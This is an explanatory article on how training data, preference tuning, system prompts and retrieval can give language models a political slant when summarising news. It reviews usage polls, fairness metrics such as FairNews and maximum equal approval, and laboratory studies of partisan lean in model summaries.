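# Whether AI summaries of news can be neutral, and how training data gives language models a political slant

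## How a language model comes to summarise the news

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot all run on such models. People often use them to summarise the news. They paste in an article or ask what happened today, and get back a few sentences or bullet points. Some web browsers also offer summaries at the press of a button. Many people see summaries without asking for them, because search engines put them above the links and some news outlets print them at the top of their stories.

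Any summary leaves out most of the article. At newspapers, editors decide what stays, and readers have long argued about the editors' politics. When a language model summarises the news, how it selects what stays depends on the text its developer trained it on and the instructions it is given. This raises the questions of whether such summaries can be politically neutral and, where they are not, how much of the slant comes from the training data.

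### How many people get news this way

Estimates of the share of Americans who use AI for news in 2026 run from 7% to 46%, and much of that spread comes from the wording of the question. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite a March poll in which 46% of Americans used AI to get the news at least occasionally. The 7% comes from a May Gallup poll, reported in Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), and counts only people who rely on AI for news "a great deal" or "a fair amount". In the same Gallup poll, 57% said they do not use AI for news at all, which leaves roughly 43% who use it at least a little, close to the March figure.

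The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked only about chatbots. In its August survey, 15% of adults got news from them at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while another 20% did so rarely and 65% never did (Haner, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 2026). Two other polls found slightly lower shares, 13% in Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), also from Pew, and 11% in AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026). More than a third of American adults appear to have tried getting news from a chatbot, and perhaps one in seven does so with any regularity.

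The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the countries it covered, though only 1% of people called AI their main source of news. Among those who use chatbots for news, 34% use them to summarise it, and this is the most common use in Canada and the UK.

Far more people come across AI summaries while searching. In Pew's August survey, 77% of American adults saw them in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Across nine countries, 57% had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Not all of those search answers concern the news. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns off its AI answers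 for some searches about breaking stories but shows them for background questions about the same events.

In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the source. So by their own account, more than half of these users do not often open the original article, and a reader who never opens it cannot see what the summary left out.

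### One article, two accurate summaries

Here is a short invented news story:

> The state senate voted 21 to 18 on Tuesday to limit yearly rent increases to 5%. The state's housing department says rents have risen 31% in four years, a figure supporters cited throughout the debate. The legislature's budget office expects the cap to save the average tenant $640 a year. It also expects builders to build 8% fewer rental homes over the next decade, although the cap exempts buildings less than 15 years old. The bill's sponsor said families "can't plan a life around a rent they can't predict". The opposition leader called the bill "a sure way to stop anyone building". The governor has not said whether she will sign it.

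A model could shorten it like this:

> The state senate has voted to protect tenants from steep rent increases. Rents have risen 31% in four years, and the legislature's budget office expects the bill's 5% cap to save the average tenant $640 a year. The sponsor said families "can't plan a life around a rent they can't predict".

Or like this:

> The state senate has narrowly approved government limits on rent, 21 to 18. The legislature's budget office expects builders to put up 8% fewer rental homes over the next decade, and the opposition leader called the bill "a sure way to stop anyone building". Supporters say rents have been rising.

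Both summaries would pass a fact-check, yet someone who read only the tenants' version would probably favour the bill, and someone who read only the builders' version would probably have doubts. Each summary includes only one half of the budget office's forecast. Both leave out the exemption for newer buildings, which is directly relevant to whether the cap would put builders off. Rising rents come near the top of the tenants' version and last in the builders' version. "Protect tenants" and "government limits on rent" describe the same clause. The 31% figure came from a state department, but the builders' version attributes it to supporters, which makes it sound like a talking point. "Narrowly" is an accurate description of a 21 to 18 vote, but it makes the bill sound shaky.

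Framing is the choice of facts, order, words and attributions that suggests how readers should understand an event. The media scholar Robert Entman, whose work shaped the idea, defined it in 1993 as picking out some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do about it (Willamette University, *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). All news has framing in this sense, since no one can report everything.

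Slant is a narrower term for the consistent tendency of a text or a model to favour one political side through content, emphasis or wording. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) measured it in newspapers by checking whether a paper's language was closer to that of Republicans or of Democrats in Congress. A measure like this places a paper that writes "death tax" closer to the Republicans and one that writes "estate tax" closer to the Democrats. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), a study of the summarisers built into web browsers, instead used a language model to rate each text from far left to far right on its framing, tone and evaluative language.

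The word "consistent" matters in that definition because language models have some randomness built in, so the same request may produce the tenants' version today and the builders' version tomorrow. A few hundred summaries that lean the same way are therefore much better evidence about a model than a single lopsided one, which may be due to chance.

Readers need more than accuracy from a summary. A summary is faithful if the source article (the news text being summarised) supports all of its statements and it also keeps that article's emphasis. Both summaries of the rent bill make only supported statements, but neither keeps the emphasis of its source article.

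### How a model is made, and where a slant could get in

**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer gathers a huge, general collection of web pages, books, news archives, forum posts and computer code. Software splits this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This value is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average much more. After trillions of these predictions, the developer has a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet very good at following requests.

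Suppose that most of the text about rent caps in the collection also mentions housing shortages. The model then becomes more likely to use the word "shortage" when it writes about rent caps. If most of the text mentions evictions instead, the model learns that association. The developer's engineers decide which sites to include, which to filter out as low quality and how heavily to weight each kind of source. Nobody could check the politics of every line, but a quality filter might remove more from one side than the other. Publishers also change the mix when they block the developer's software from collecting their pages.

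Fine-tuning is all the training that follows pretraining. It uses smaller, chosen sets of data to shape how the model answers. Some of this data consists of maths and coding problems with checkable answers, which have little to do with politics. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning matter most for news summaries.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, the developer collects example requests and pairs each with the kind of answer it wants. The model still trains by predicting the next token, but now it learns to predict good answers. Employees or contractors write some of the examples, and other language models write many of them. If the writers of a few thousand example news summaries unthinkingly put "critics say" before one party's claims and stated the other party's claims without attribution, the model would learn that habit while learning how to summarise. When another model writes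 the examples, its habits can be passed on in the same way.

**Preference tuning** trains a model on pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, has marked one as better. The developer writes the guidelines for these judgments and picks who makes them. Often it then trains a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers, and uses the scores to train the main model. The usual method fits the scores so that the chance of answer A being preferred to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are their scores.

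Suppose 60% of raters prefer the tenants' version of the rent story. The gap between the two versions' scores, *a* − *b*, is then about 0.41. Training now pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal mathematical solution, training multiplies the odds of the tenants' version over the builders' version by e^((*a* − *b*)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model began by writing the two equally often and β is 0.1, a common choice, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model then writes the tenants' version 98% of the time, though only 60% of raters preferred it. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, so the actual figure may differ, but the example shows how a mild preference shared by raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Some developers skip the reward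 model and train directly on the pairs. The best-known method for this, direct preference optimisation, has the same ideal solution and so the same tendency.

This can happen even when raters aren't thinking about politics. They may prefer answers that sound clear, kind or well sourced, and such answers may use one side's vocabulary more often. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which optimising models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias. They also cite research in which training on diverse viewpoints after pretraining led models to summarise several positions instead of taking one, so developers can also use this stage to reduce a slant.

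After training, a developer can still steer the model with a **system prompt**, a set of standing instructions that it places before the user's request. A company that builds a news app on someone else's model can usually write its own. A system prompt could include "give three bullet points" or "always include the main objection to a policy", and the second instruction would have changed the tenants' version of the rent story. Editing a system prompt takes minutes and requires no retraining. Metaxa and Engler note that these instructions substantially affect what models write and that companies are inconsistent about disclosing changes to them. Many chatbots now also store facts about each user between conversations, so two people may get different summaries of the same story.

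For a question like "what happened with the rent bill?" a chatbot also needs **retrieval**. The system turns the question into one or more web searches, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and software copies passages from some of them into the model's input before the model writes its answer. Whoever runs the search engine controls the ranking, and publishers decide whether their pages can appear in it. The search terms also matter, since "rent control shortage" and "rent cap tenants" will return different articles.

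### Opinions, summaries and sources

A language model states opinions when asked, summarises texts it is given, and picks sources when it has to find the news itself. These are separate behaviours, but they are easy to confuse, and headlines about "biased AI" are often based only on the opinions.

Researchers have mostly measured those opinions with multiple-choice political quizzes. *MillStone* (2025) reviews several of these studies and reports that they all found a broadly centre-left lean by American standards, but that answers are very sensitive to how the question is worded. The lean may not carry over from general opinions to concrete ones. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the country's parliament. The models agreed most with members on the left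 and steadily less with those further right, as in earlier work. Barmettler then asked nine leading models how they would vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, and the pattern did not hold. Two of the models answered "no" to between 83% and 94% of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike, which looks more like caution about change than a left-wing position.

If stated opinions are a poor guide to votes, there is not much reason to trust them as a guide to summaries. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) describes a test in which models summarised equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, so an even summary would draw about a third of its content from each group. For most models, right-leaning content made up between 38% and 66% of the summary, and centrist content between 4% and 22%. Smaller versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, leaned left instead. The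 overall result is roughly the opposite of what the quizzes suggest, although the studies did not all use the same models. The paper suggests that centrist content may be lost because of the pretraining text or the task of summarising itself. The second explanation seems plausible, since blunt claims survive shortening better than qualified ones.

Still, a model's opinions and its rewording are somewhat connected. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models told to polish people's social media posts without changing the meaning shifted the posts' stance anyway. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the shift it introduced was 0.41, so the opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in the shifts (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Polishing a post is a different task from summarising an article, so this result may not apply to news summaries.

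*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) classified the news outlets that AI search tools cited as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Left-leaning outlets made up 26.3% of the news citations from Google's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 14.5% from OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets made up 1.2% at most, and nearly all the rest were centrist. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found a similar tilt in sources, but much of it comes from the task, because the test claims were taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and around half of the answers linked to PolitiFact's own article.

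The outlets that AI search tools cited most in the study were also overwhelmingly high in quality, so a system that ranked pages only on reliability might produce much the same list without any political aim. Whether that counts as slant depends on what one considers a neutral selection. Either way, a chatbot that drew on a similar mix of outlets could summarise every article it found faithfully, and its users would still read about the rent bill almost entirely as centrist and left-leaning newsrooms had reported it.

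## What "neutral" can mean for a summary

A chatbot that faithfully summarises a left-leaning newsroom's report on a rent bill passes on the newsroom's slant. Some people would call the summary neutral because the model added nothing of its own. Others would want the model to remove the slant or include the other side. Researchers have developed measures for each of these ideas, and they often give different results for the same summary.

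### Keeping the slant or taking it out

The simplest standard is faithfulness, which means a summary should lean left or right as much as the article does. Anyone can check this by comparing the two, without deciding where the political centre is. The drawback is that readers get the article's slant, often without knowing much about the outlet.

*NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) gives models a different task, which is to summarize three articles about one event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning American outlet. The summary must keep the key facts and remove as much of the slanted framing as possible. For example, after a fatal shooting in Portland, one headline used the words "suspect" and "right-wing protester", while another used "gunman" and "victim".

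For comparison, Lee and colleagues used summaries by expert writers at AllSides, a website that shows coverage from left, centre and right side by side. Their measure of tone works in three steps:

1. Delete every word of the model's summary that also appears in the expert's summary.
2. Look up the remaining words in a dictionary that scores how pleasant each word is from 0 to 1, and keep those above 0.65 or below 0.35.
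3. Add up the kept words' scores for arousal, meaning emotional intensity. A lower total means a more neutral tone.

The first step keeps the measure from counting grim words against a summary when a fair report needs them, such as "riot" in a report of a riot. When people compared 50 pairs of summaries and picked the more biased one in each, the measure matched their choice 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues chose raters from outside the United States to limit the influence of party loyalty.

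The measure depends on the experts, because it doesn't penalize a loaded word that the expert also used. It also cannot detect a missing fact. The tenants' version of the rent story omits the forecast of 8% fewer new homes, and leaving it out adds no emotional words. Lee and colleagues separately check how much of the expert's wording reappears in the model's summary.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* uses five measures on a collection of news articles called FairNews. One of them, **Neutralisation**, measures tone. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) labels each sentence positive, negative or neutral, and the score is the share of sentences labelled neutral. This requires no expert summary, but the classifier may label an accurate sentence about a terrible event as negative.

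Another of the five, **Entity Sentiment Similarity**, measures how closely a summary's portrayal of each person matches the sources. Software finds the two names that appear most often in both the sources and the summary, then calculates what share of their mentions is positive, neutral or negative in each. The score is the distance between the sources' shares and the summary's, so 0 is best. In one example, the sources' mentions of Robert Mueller, who led the investigation into Russian meddling in the 2016 US election, were 95% neutral and 5% negative. The summary's were 33% neutral and 67% negative. The distance is 0.62 because 62% of the total moved one step, from neutral to negative.

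No summary can get the best score on both of these measures unless the source article is neutral. Suppose a partisan newspaper column about a senator has ten sentences, eight negative and two neutral. A summary that keeps this portrayal scores 0.20 on Neutralisation. A summary with only neutral sentences scores a perfect 1, but its portrayal of the senator is 0.80 away from the column's.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* gives a real example of this. Donald Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani had objected heatedly to the jailing of Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman. The summary reported in calm language that Giuliani criticised the judge's decision and thought Manafort's actions were not serious enough for jail. The share of neutral sentences rose from 38% in the sources to 44% in the summary, which counts as an improvement, but readers could no longer tell how heated Giuliani had been.

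Attributing opinions to their source can make a summary partly neutral. "The columnist calls the senator a coward" keeps the attack and makes clear who made it, which is probably what most people want from a summary of an opinion column. But a sentiment classifier might still label the sentence negative, and the reader still gets only the columnist's side.

### Dividing the space between sources

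When a model summarises several articles at once, it also has to divide the space among them. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) describes two common rules. Equal representation gives every group the same amount of the summary. Proportional representation gives each group the same share of the summary as it had of the input. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018), an early study of fairness in summaries, recommends neither rule because different uses may need different kinds of fairness.

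FairNews has a measure for each. For **Equal Fairness**, a classifier labels every sentence of the summary left, centre or right. The score is the gap between the largest share and the smallest:

gap = max(*L*, *C*, *R*) − min(*L*, *C*, *R*)

**Ratio Fairness** is the Wasserstein distance between the mix of sources and the mix in the summary. This is the least effort needed to turn one mix into the other, where effort means the share moved times the number of steps it moves. If left, centre and right are one step apart, the formula becomes:

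distance = |*L*(sources) − *L*(summary)| + |*R*(sources) − *R*(summary)|

Zero is the best score on both. Suppose a model has ten sources, six left-leaning, two centrist and two right-leaning, and writes a fifteen-sentence summary.

| Summary | Left | Centre | Right | Gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| In proportion to the sources | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0 |
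| Compromise | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If a summary gives equal thirds, the left's share falls from 60% to 33% and the right's rises from 20% to 33%. These changes add up to a distance of 0.27 + 0.13 = 0.40. In the proportional summary, the gap between left and right is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

The compromise doesn't solve the problem, because the gap and the distance always add up to at least 0.40 here. The left leads the right by 0.40 in the sources. Reducing that lead increases the distance by at least the same amount, and the gap is never smaller than the lead that remains. Both scores can be zero only when the sources are evenly split.

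Which rule is better depends on why six of the ten sources lean left, which neither rule takes into account. If the search engine favoured left-leaning outlets, a proportional summary repeats that bias. If most outlets looked at the evidence and reached the same conclusion, a summary split into equal thirds exaggerates the doubt.

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) points out that the proportional rule also handles repetition poorly. If all six left-leaning outlets reprinted one news agency's report, a proportional summary would need nine sentences for what could be said in one or two. A language model can also cover several articles in a single sentence by writing "most outlets reported". The paper proposes a measure, Equal Coverage, that compares how well the summary covers each group's articles.

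*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) explains the calculation. For each article, software estimates the probability that each sentence of the summary covers it, and averages these probabilities. It then subtracts the average for all articles, which shows whether the article got more or less coverage than average. It averages these differences within each group, drops the minus signs and averages across the groups to get a score, where zero is again the best.

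In the ten-source example, if the articles in each group all say the same thing, a sentence covers either a whole group or none of it. The equal-thirds summary then scores 0 and the proportional summary scores 0.21. If instead every article makes its own points and each sentence covers just one article, the equal-thirds summary scores 0.06 and the proportional summary scores 0. Which summary does better on this measure therefore depends on how much the sources repeat each other.

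The last FairNews measure, **Entity Coverage**, is the percentage of people, organisations and places named in the sources that are also named in the summary. The reasoning is that when a summary drops a critic's name, it usually drops the criticism too. In one example, a summary kept 8 of 74 names (10.8%) and lost all the Democratic critics. Any short summary has to drop most names, so the score is mainly useful for comparing summaries of similar length.

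None of the three model families in the study did well on all five measures. Even a summary that did could be slanted, because the measures mostly count proportions and can miss a loaded word in an otherwise balanced text. Ratio Fairness is also flawed because, in practice, it treats the classifier's confidence in each label as that side's share of the summary. If the classifier is 80% sure a summary leans right, the measure wrongly counts 80% of the summary as right-leaning.

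### Asking people on both sides

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval". People on each side of a controversial topic judge whether an answer fairly includes their view. As many as possible on each side should say that it does, and the percentage who say so should be the same on each side. Stray presents this as a numerical version of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

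Stray rejects the idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but the model might achieve this by hiding good arguments and important facts, since these change minds. Accuracy alone doesn't make a text neutral either, because a text can mislead using only true statements, as the two versions of the rent story do.

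*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality formally. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer, each from 0 to 1. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest difference |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

Here is how that would work for the rent bill, with invented scores:

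| Summary | Supporters of the cap | Opponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' version | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Builders' version | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Both halves of the forecast | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| "The senate voted on a rent bill" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The last summary has the smallest difference, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the summary with the whole forecast. The summary with the whole forecast is therefore the neutral one of the four. Without the frontier condition, a summary that told readers almost nothing could count as neutral because everyone disliked it equally.

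Stray and colleagues tested the definition with 7,434 Americans across 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took 200 questions from Reddit and collected ordinary answers from five models. They also had GPT write an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a paragraph. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answers averaged 0.68 with the conservative side and 0.69 with the liberal side, and came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favored and below 0.50 with the other.

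People's approval fell fairly little when an answer also included their opponents' view. A score of 0.68 is mild approval, since 0.5 on this scale is neither approval nor disapproval and 0.75 is "agree". The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

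The participants rated answers to questions, so the results may not carry over to news summaries. To apply the definition to a summary, someone would first have to decide what the dispute is and who the sides are, which is easy for the rent bill but harder for a story about a war with five parties. But the definition doesn't require every dispute to fit on a left-right scale. In the study's data, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether people were otherwise liberal or conservative.

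It is also unclear which sides should count. Stray and colleagues suggest that an answer with room for *k* positions should represent the view of any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population, or a quarter if there is room for four. Critics of formal equality argue that treating a strong and a weak side alike preserves the strong side's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval already gives a small group more weight than its numbers would, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful.

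Maximum equal approval can also conflict with faithfulness. If a column is fiercely partisan, readers on the other side may well disapprove of an accurate summary of it. The definition suits a question like "what happened with the rent bill?" much better than a request to summarize one article.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no AI system can avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. Several of their reasons apply to summaries. A moderate position is still a position, so moving every summary towards the centre favours centrists. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. No one could confirm that a system was neutral either, since its effects on people are uncertain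 and its makers' intentions are hidden.

They also point to the political views of the people behind a model's training data, and to the randomness in its answers.

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) draw on the political theory of Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, who held that the idea of ideological neutrality makes little sense, and of Chantal Mouffe, who wants democracies to let opposing views compete openly. They therefore compare 19 models only with each other, not with a supposed neutral point. In the study's 2024 preprint, they warn that governments could abuse laws that require neutral AI. They prefer rules that make developers disclose their design choices and that keep a few models from dominating.

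On this view, several summarisers that openly declare different slants would be better than one that claims to have none. Stray and colleagues worry instead that each political camp will end up trusting only its own AI, and they want at least some systems that everyone trusts. The case for several summarisers depends largely on whether people would compare their summaries. Most people who use chatbots for news don't often open even the original article, so it seems unlikely that many would read three summaries of it.

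Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they describe eight ways to approximate it:

- refuse to answer
- give related information without answering directly
- present all reasonable views
- label the slant of an answer
- treat all users and topics alike
- match the user's own views
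- publish the system's general slant
- encourage a variety of systems with different slants

All of these have drawbacks. A refusal is useless to someone who wants the news, a summary that includes every reasonable view soon becomes as long as the article, and a system that matches its users' views may strengthen those views.

Equal treatment looks especially useful for summaries because it is easy to test. A tester can give a model a left-leaning and a right-leaning article about the same event and check whether it softens their slants equally. The tester needs a way to measure slant but doesn't have to decide where the neutral point is.

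The impossibility argument shows that no summary will meet everyone's standard, and the ten-source example proves this for two of the standards. Some summaries can still be less slanted than others. A version of the rent story that includes both halves of the budget office's forecast is more faithful than the tenants' version and divides the space more evenly, and people on both sides would probably find it fairer overall.

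### When one side has its facts wrong

Balance can mislead. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters, starting in 1949, to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe it led stations to avoid such issues altogether. More generally, critics say neutrality in news can give fringe views equal time and make weak claims look as good as strong ones. Fisher and colleagues raise the same concern about AI systems that present every view as equally credible.

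Suppose the opposition leader in the rent story had also said rents were falling, although the housing department's figures show a rise of 31% in four years. A model could write, "Supporters say rents have risen. Opponents say they have fallen." This summary gives the two sides equal space and its tone is calm, but a reader would conclude that nobody knows whether rents have risen.

Faithfulness prevents this only if the source article includes the department's figure. If the reporter left it out, a faithful summary repeats the mistake. The proportional rule can help or do harm, depending on whether most of the sources have the facts right.

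Stray and colleagues limited their test to questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect their standard to favour accuracy on factual questions too, because people will object to misleading arguments, but they haven't tested this. But people can only object to errors they recognise. Readers who believe rents are falling might disapprove of a summary that corrects them, which would give a developer aiming for equal approval a reason to soften the correction.

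A better approach is to treat the facts and the values in a story separately. The summary can state that rents rose by 31%, name the housing department as the source and say that the opposition leader's claim contradicts the department's figures. It can then fairly present both sides' arguments about whether the cap does more good than harm. Forecasts fall between facts and values. The 8% drop in new rental homes is an estimate that other economists might dispute, so the summary should attribute it to the budget office.

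Someone still has to decide which facts are settled, and people with different politics often trust different sources. The approach also makes slant harder to measure. The corrected summary contains an unflattering sentence about the opposition leader and none about the bill's sponsor, so a test that compares how a summary portrays the two sides could count it as slanted. A model that corrected every false claim by the same standard would look biased on such a test whenever one side made more false claims.

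## Laboratory tests of summaries and of article ratings

In a laboratory test of summaries, researchers choose the articles, send several models the same request and measure the slant of the models' output. The search engine, the app and the user's history play no part, so any slant must come from the articles, the models, the wording of the request or the way slant is measured, which can be hard to separate.

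### Default summaries compared with partisan ones

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM 2, all far weaker than today's models, summarised each article three times, once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and once from a pro-Republican one.

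Vijay and colleagues wanted to know which partisan version the default summaries resembled more. They trained one classifier to tell default summaries from Democratic ones and another to tell default summaries from Republican ones. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing and means the two kinds of summary look alike. The index of slant is the difference between the two accuracies:

index = accuracy(Democratic or default?) − accuracy(Republican or default?)

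Suppose one classifier tells default summaries from Democratic ones with 60% accuracy, and another tells them from Republican ones with 69% accuracy. The index is 0.60 − 0.69 = −0.09, or −9%. The default summaries are harder to tell apart from the Democratic ones, so they count as closer to the Democrats.

The index was negative in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and topic. The most negative values were −9.49% for PaLM 2 on guns and −6.14% for LLaMA-7B on healthcare. The overall average was −2.83%, and Vicuna's average was almost zero.

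These are small differences between two weak signals. On average, the classifiers correctly separated default from Democratic summaries about 55% of the time, and default from Republican summaries about 58%. An index of zero could come from a default summary halfway between the parties, or from a model that ignored the instruction and wrote much the same summary three times.

The bigger problem is that the index leaves out the source article. On a scale from −3 (strongly Democratic) to +3 (strongly Republican), a faithful summary of an article at −2 is also at −2. If the model's default summary is faithful, and its Democratic and Republican versions are at −3 and +2, the default is one step from the Democratic version and four from the Republican one. The index would be negative although the model had added no slant. This could easily have happened, because the articles were those that turned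 up on Google News.

A negative index can also come from how a model imitates a Republican. Suppose the article and the default summary both score 0, the Democratic version scores a mild −1, and the Republican version is a caricature that scores +3. The default is again closer to the Democratic version, even though it has no slant. The study is good evidence that these four models' default summaries read a little more like their Democratic ones, but rather poor evidence that the models moved the news to the left.

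Real news articles are a better standard for measuring slant than a model's imitation of a partisan. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) asked Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. They then measured how similar each summary was to a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet's article about the same event. They used software to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculate how closely the lists matched.

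Most summaries were about equally similar to both sides' coverage. Gemini's leaned further right than GPT's, but by only 0.005 on a scale with a maximum of 1. That is about a seventh of a standard deviation, less than what statisticians usually call a small effect. However, two articles about the same event share most of their names and facts, which probably account for most of the similarity, so a loaded word or a missing forecast might hardly change the score.

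### Summaries of several articles

The test in *When Bigger Isn't Better* is harder for a model because the sources disagree. Its FairNews collection has 742 articles about 181 events, with at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning source for each event. Thirteen open models, which anyone can download, wrote the summaries. They come from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families and range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

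With balanced sources, every model fell short of the expected third of centrist content, while the direction of the remaining slant depended on the family and the size:

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 54% | 7% | 39% |
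| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 27% | 22% | 51% |

All four Llama models leaned right. The paper describes the smaller Qwen models as left-leaning, but only the smallest clearly was. The 3-billion-parameter version was evenly split, at 48% left and 48% right, and the 7-billion-parameter version leaned slightly right. The order of the articles made no detectable difference, even though earlier research found that models rely too much on whatever comes first.

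The paper's title refers to its finding that mid-sized models were the fairest overall. The evidence for this is strong for Gemma and Llama. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the 8-billion-parameter Llama each beat the other models in their family on four of the five fairness measures, though that Gemma was the worst of its family at matching the mix of its sources. The evidence for Qwen is weak. The 7-billion-parameter version was clearly best only at preserving the sources' attitude to the people they mention, while the 72-billion-parameter version had the most neutral tone and the most equal division between sides. These results suggest that a larger model is not necessarily fairer.

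The shortage of centrist content is less certain than the table suggests, because the expected and measured shares come from different methods. The expected third comes from AllSides, which rates whole outlets, while the shares in the summaries come from a classifier trained on news articles. If the classifier rarely labels any text "centre", it might find only 7% centrist content in the source articles themselves. A faithful summary of those articles would then also score 7%, and the model would wrongly appear to have removed most of the centrist content. Running the classifier on the source articles would show how much of the shortage is real.

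The outlet ratings are probably a smaller worry. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) cites an earlier measurement in which only 3.11% of articles had a different label from their outlet. The true figure may be higher, because reviewers who know where an article appeared may let the outlet influence their label.

### Summaries that crowd towards the centre

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite of FairNews. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model summarised 1,000 articles, one at a time, in about 100 tokens each, under four instructions: be faithful to the article, or write from a centrist, left or right perspective. Gemini 3 Pro labelled every summary left, centre or right without seeing the article.

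The table shows how often the judge's label matched the target. For the faithful summaries, the target was the article's own AllSides label.

| Model | Faithful | Centrist | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44% | 92% | 95% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 94% | 89% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 97% | 85% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 95% | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 95% | 52% | 32% |
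| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 41% | 89% | 12% | 7% |

When a summary missed its target, the judge had usually rated it centrist. Summaries meant to lean left or right were hardly ever rated as leaning the opposite way. Kennedy and colleagues call this pattern "center-collapse" and suggest that safety training causes it by making models use cautious, middle-of-the-road language. They think Grok 4 may be the exception because its developer, xAI, tries to avoid refusals on controversial subjects. The safety-training explanation is plausible for the partisan instructions, which a cautious model might well water down, but it remains a guess because the study did not vary the safety training.

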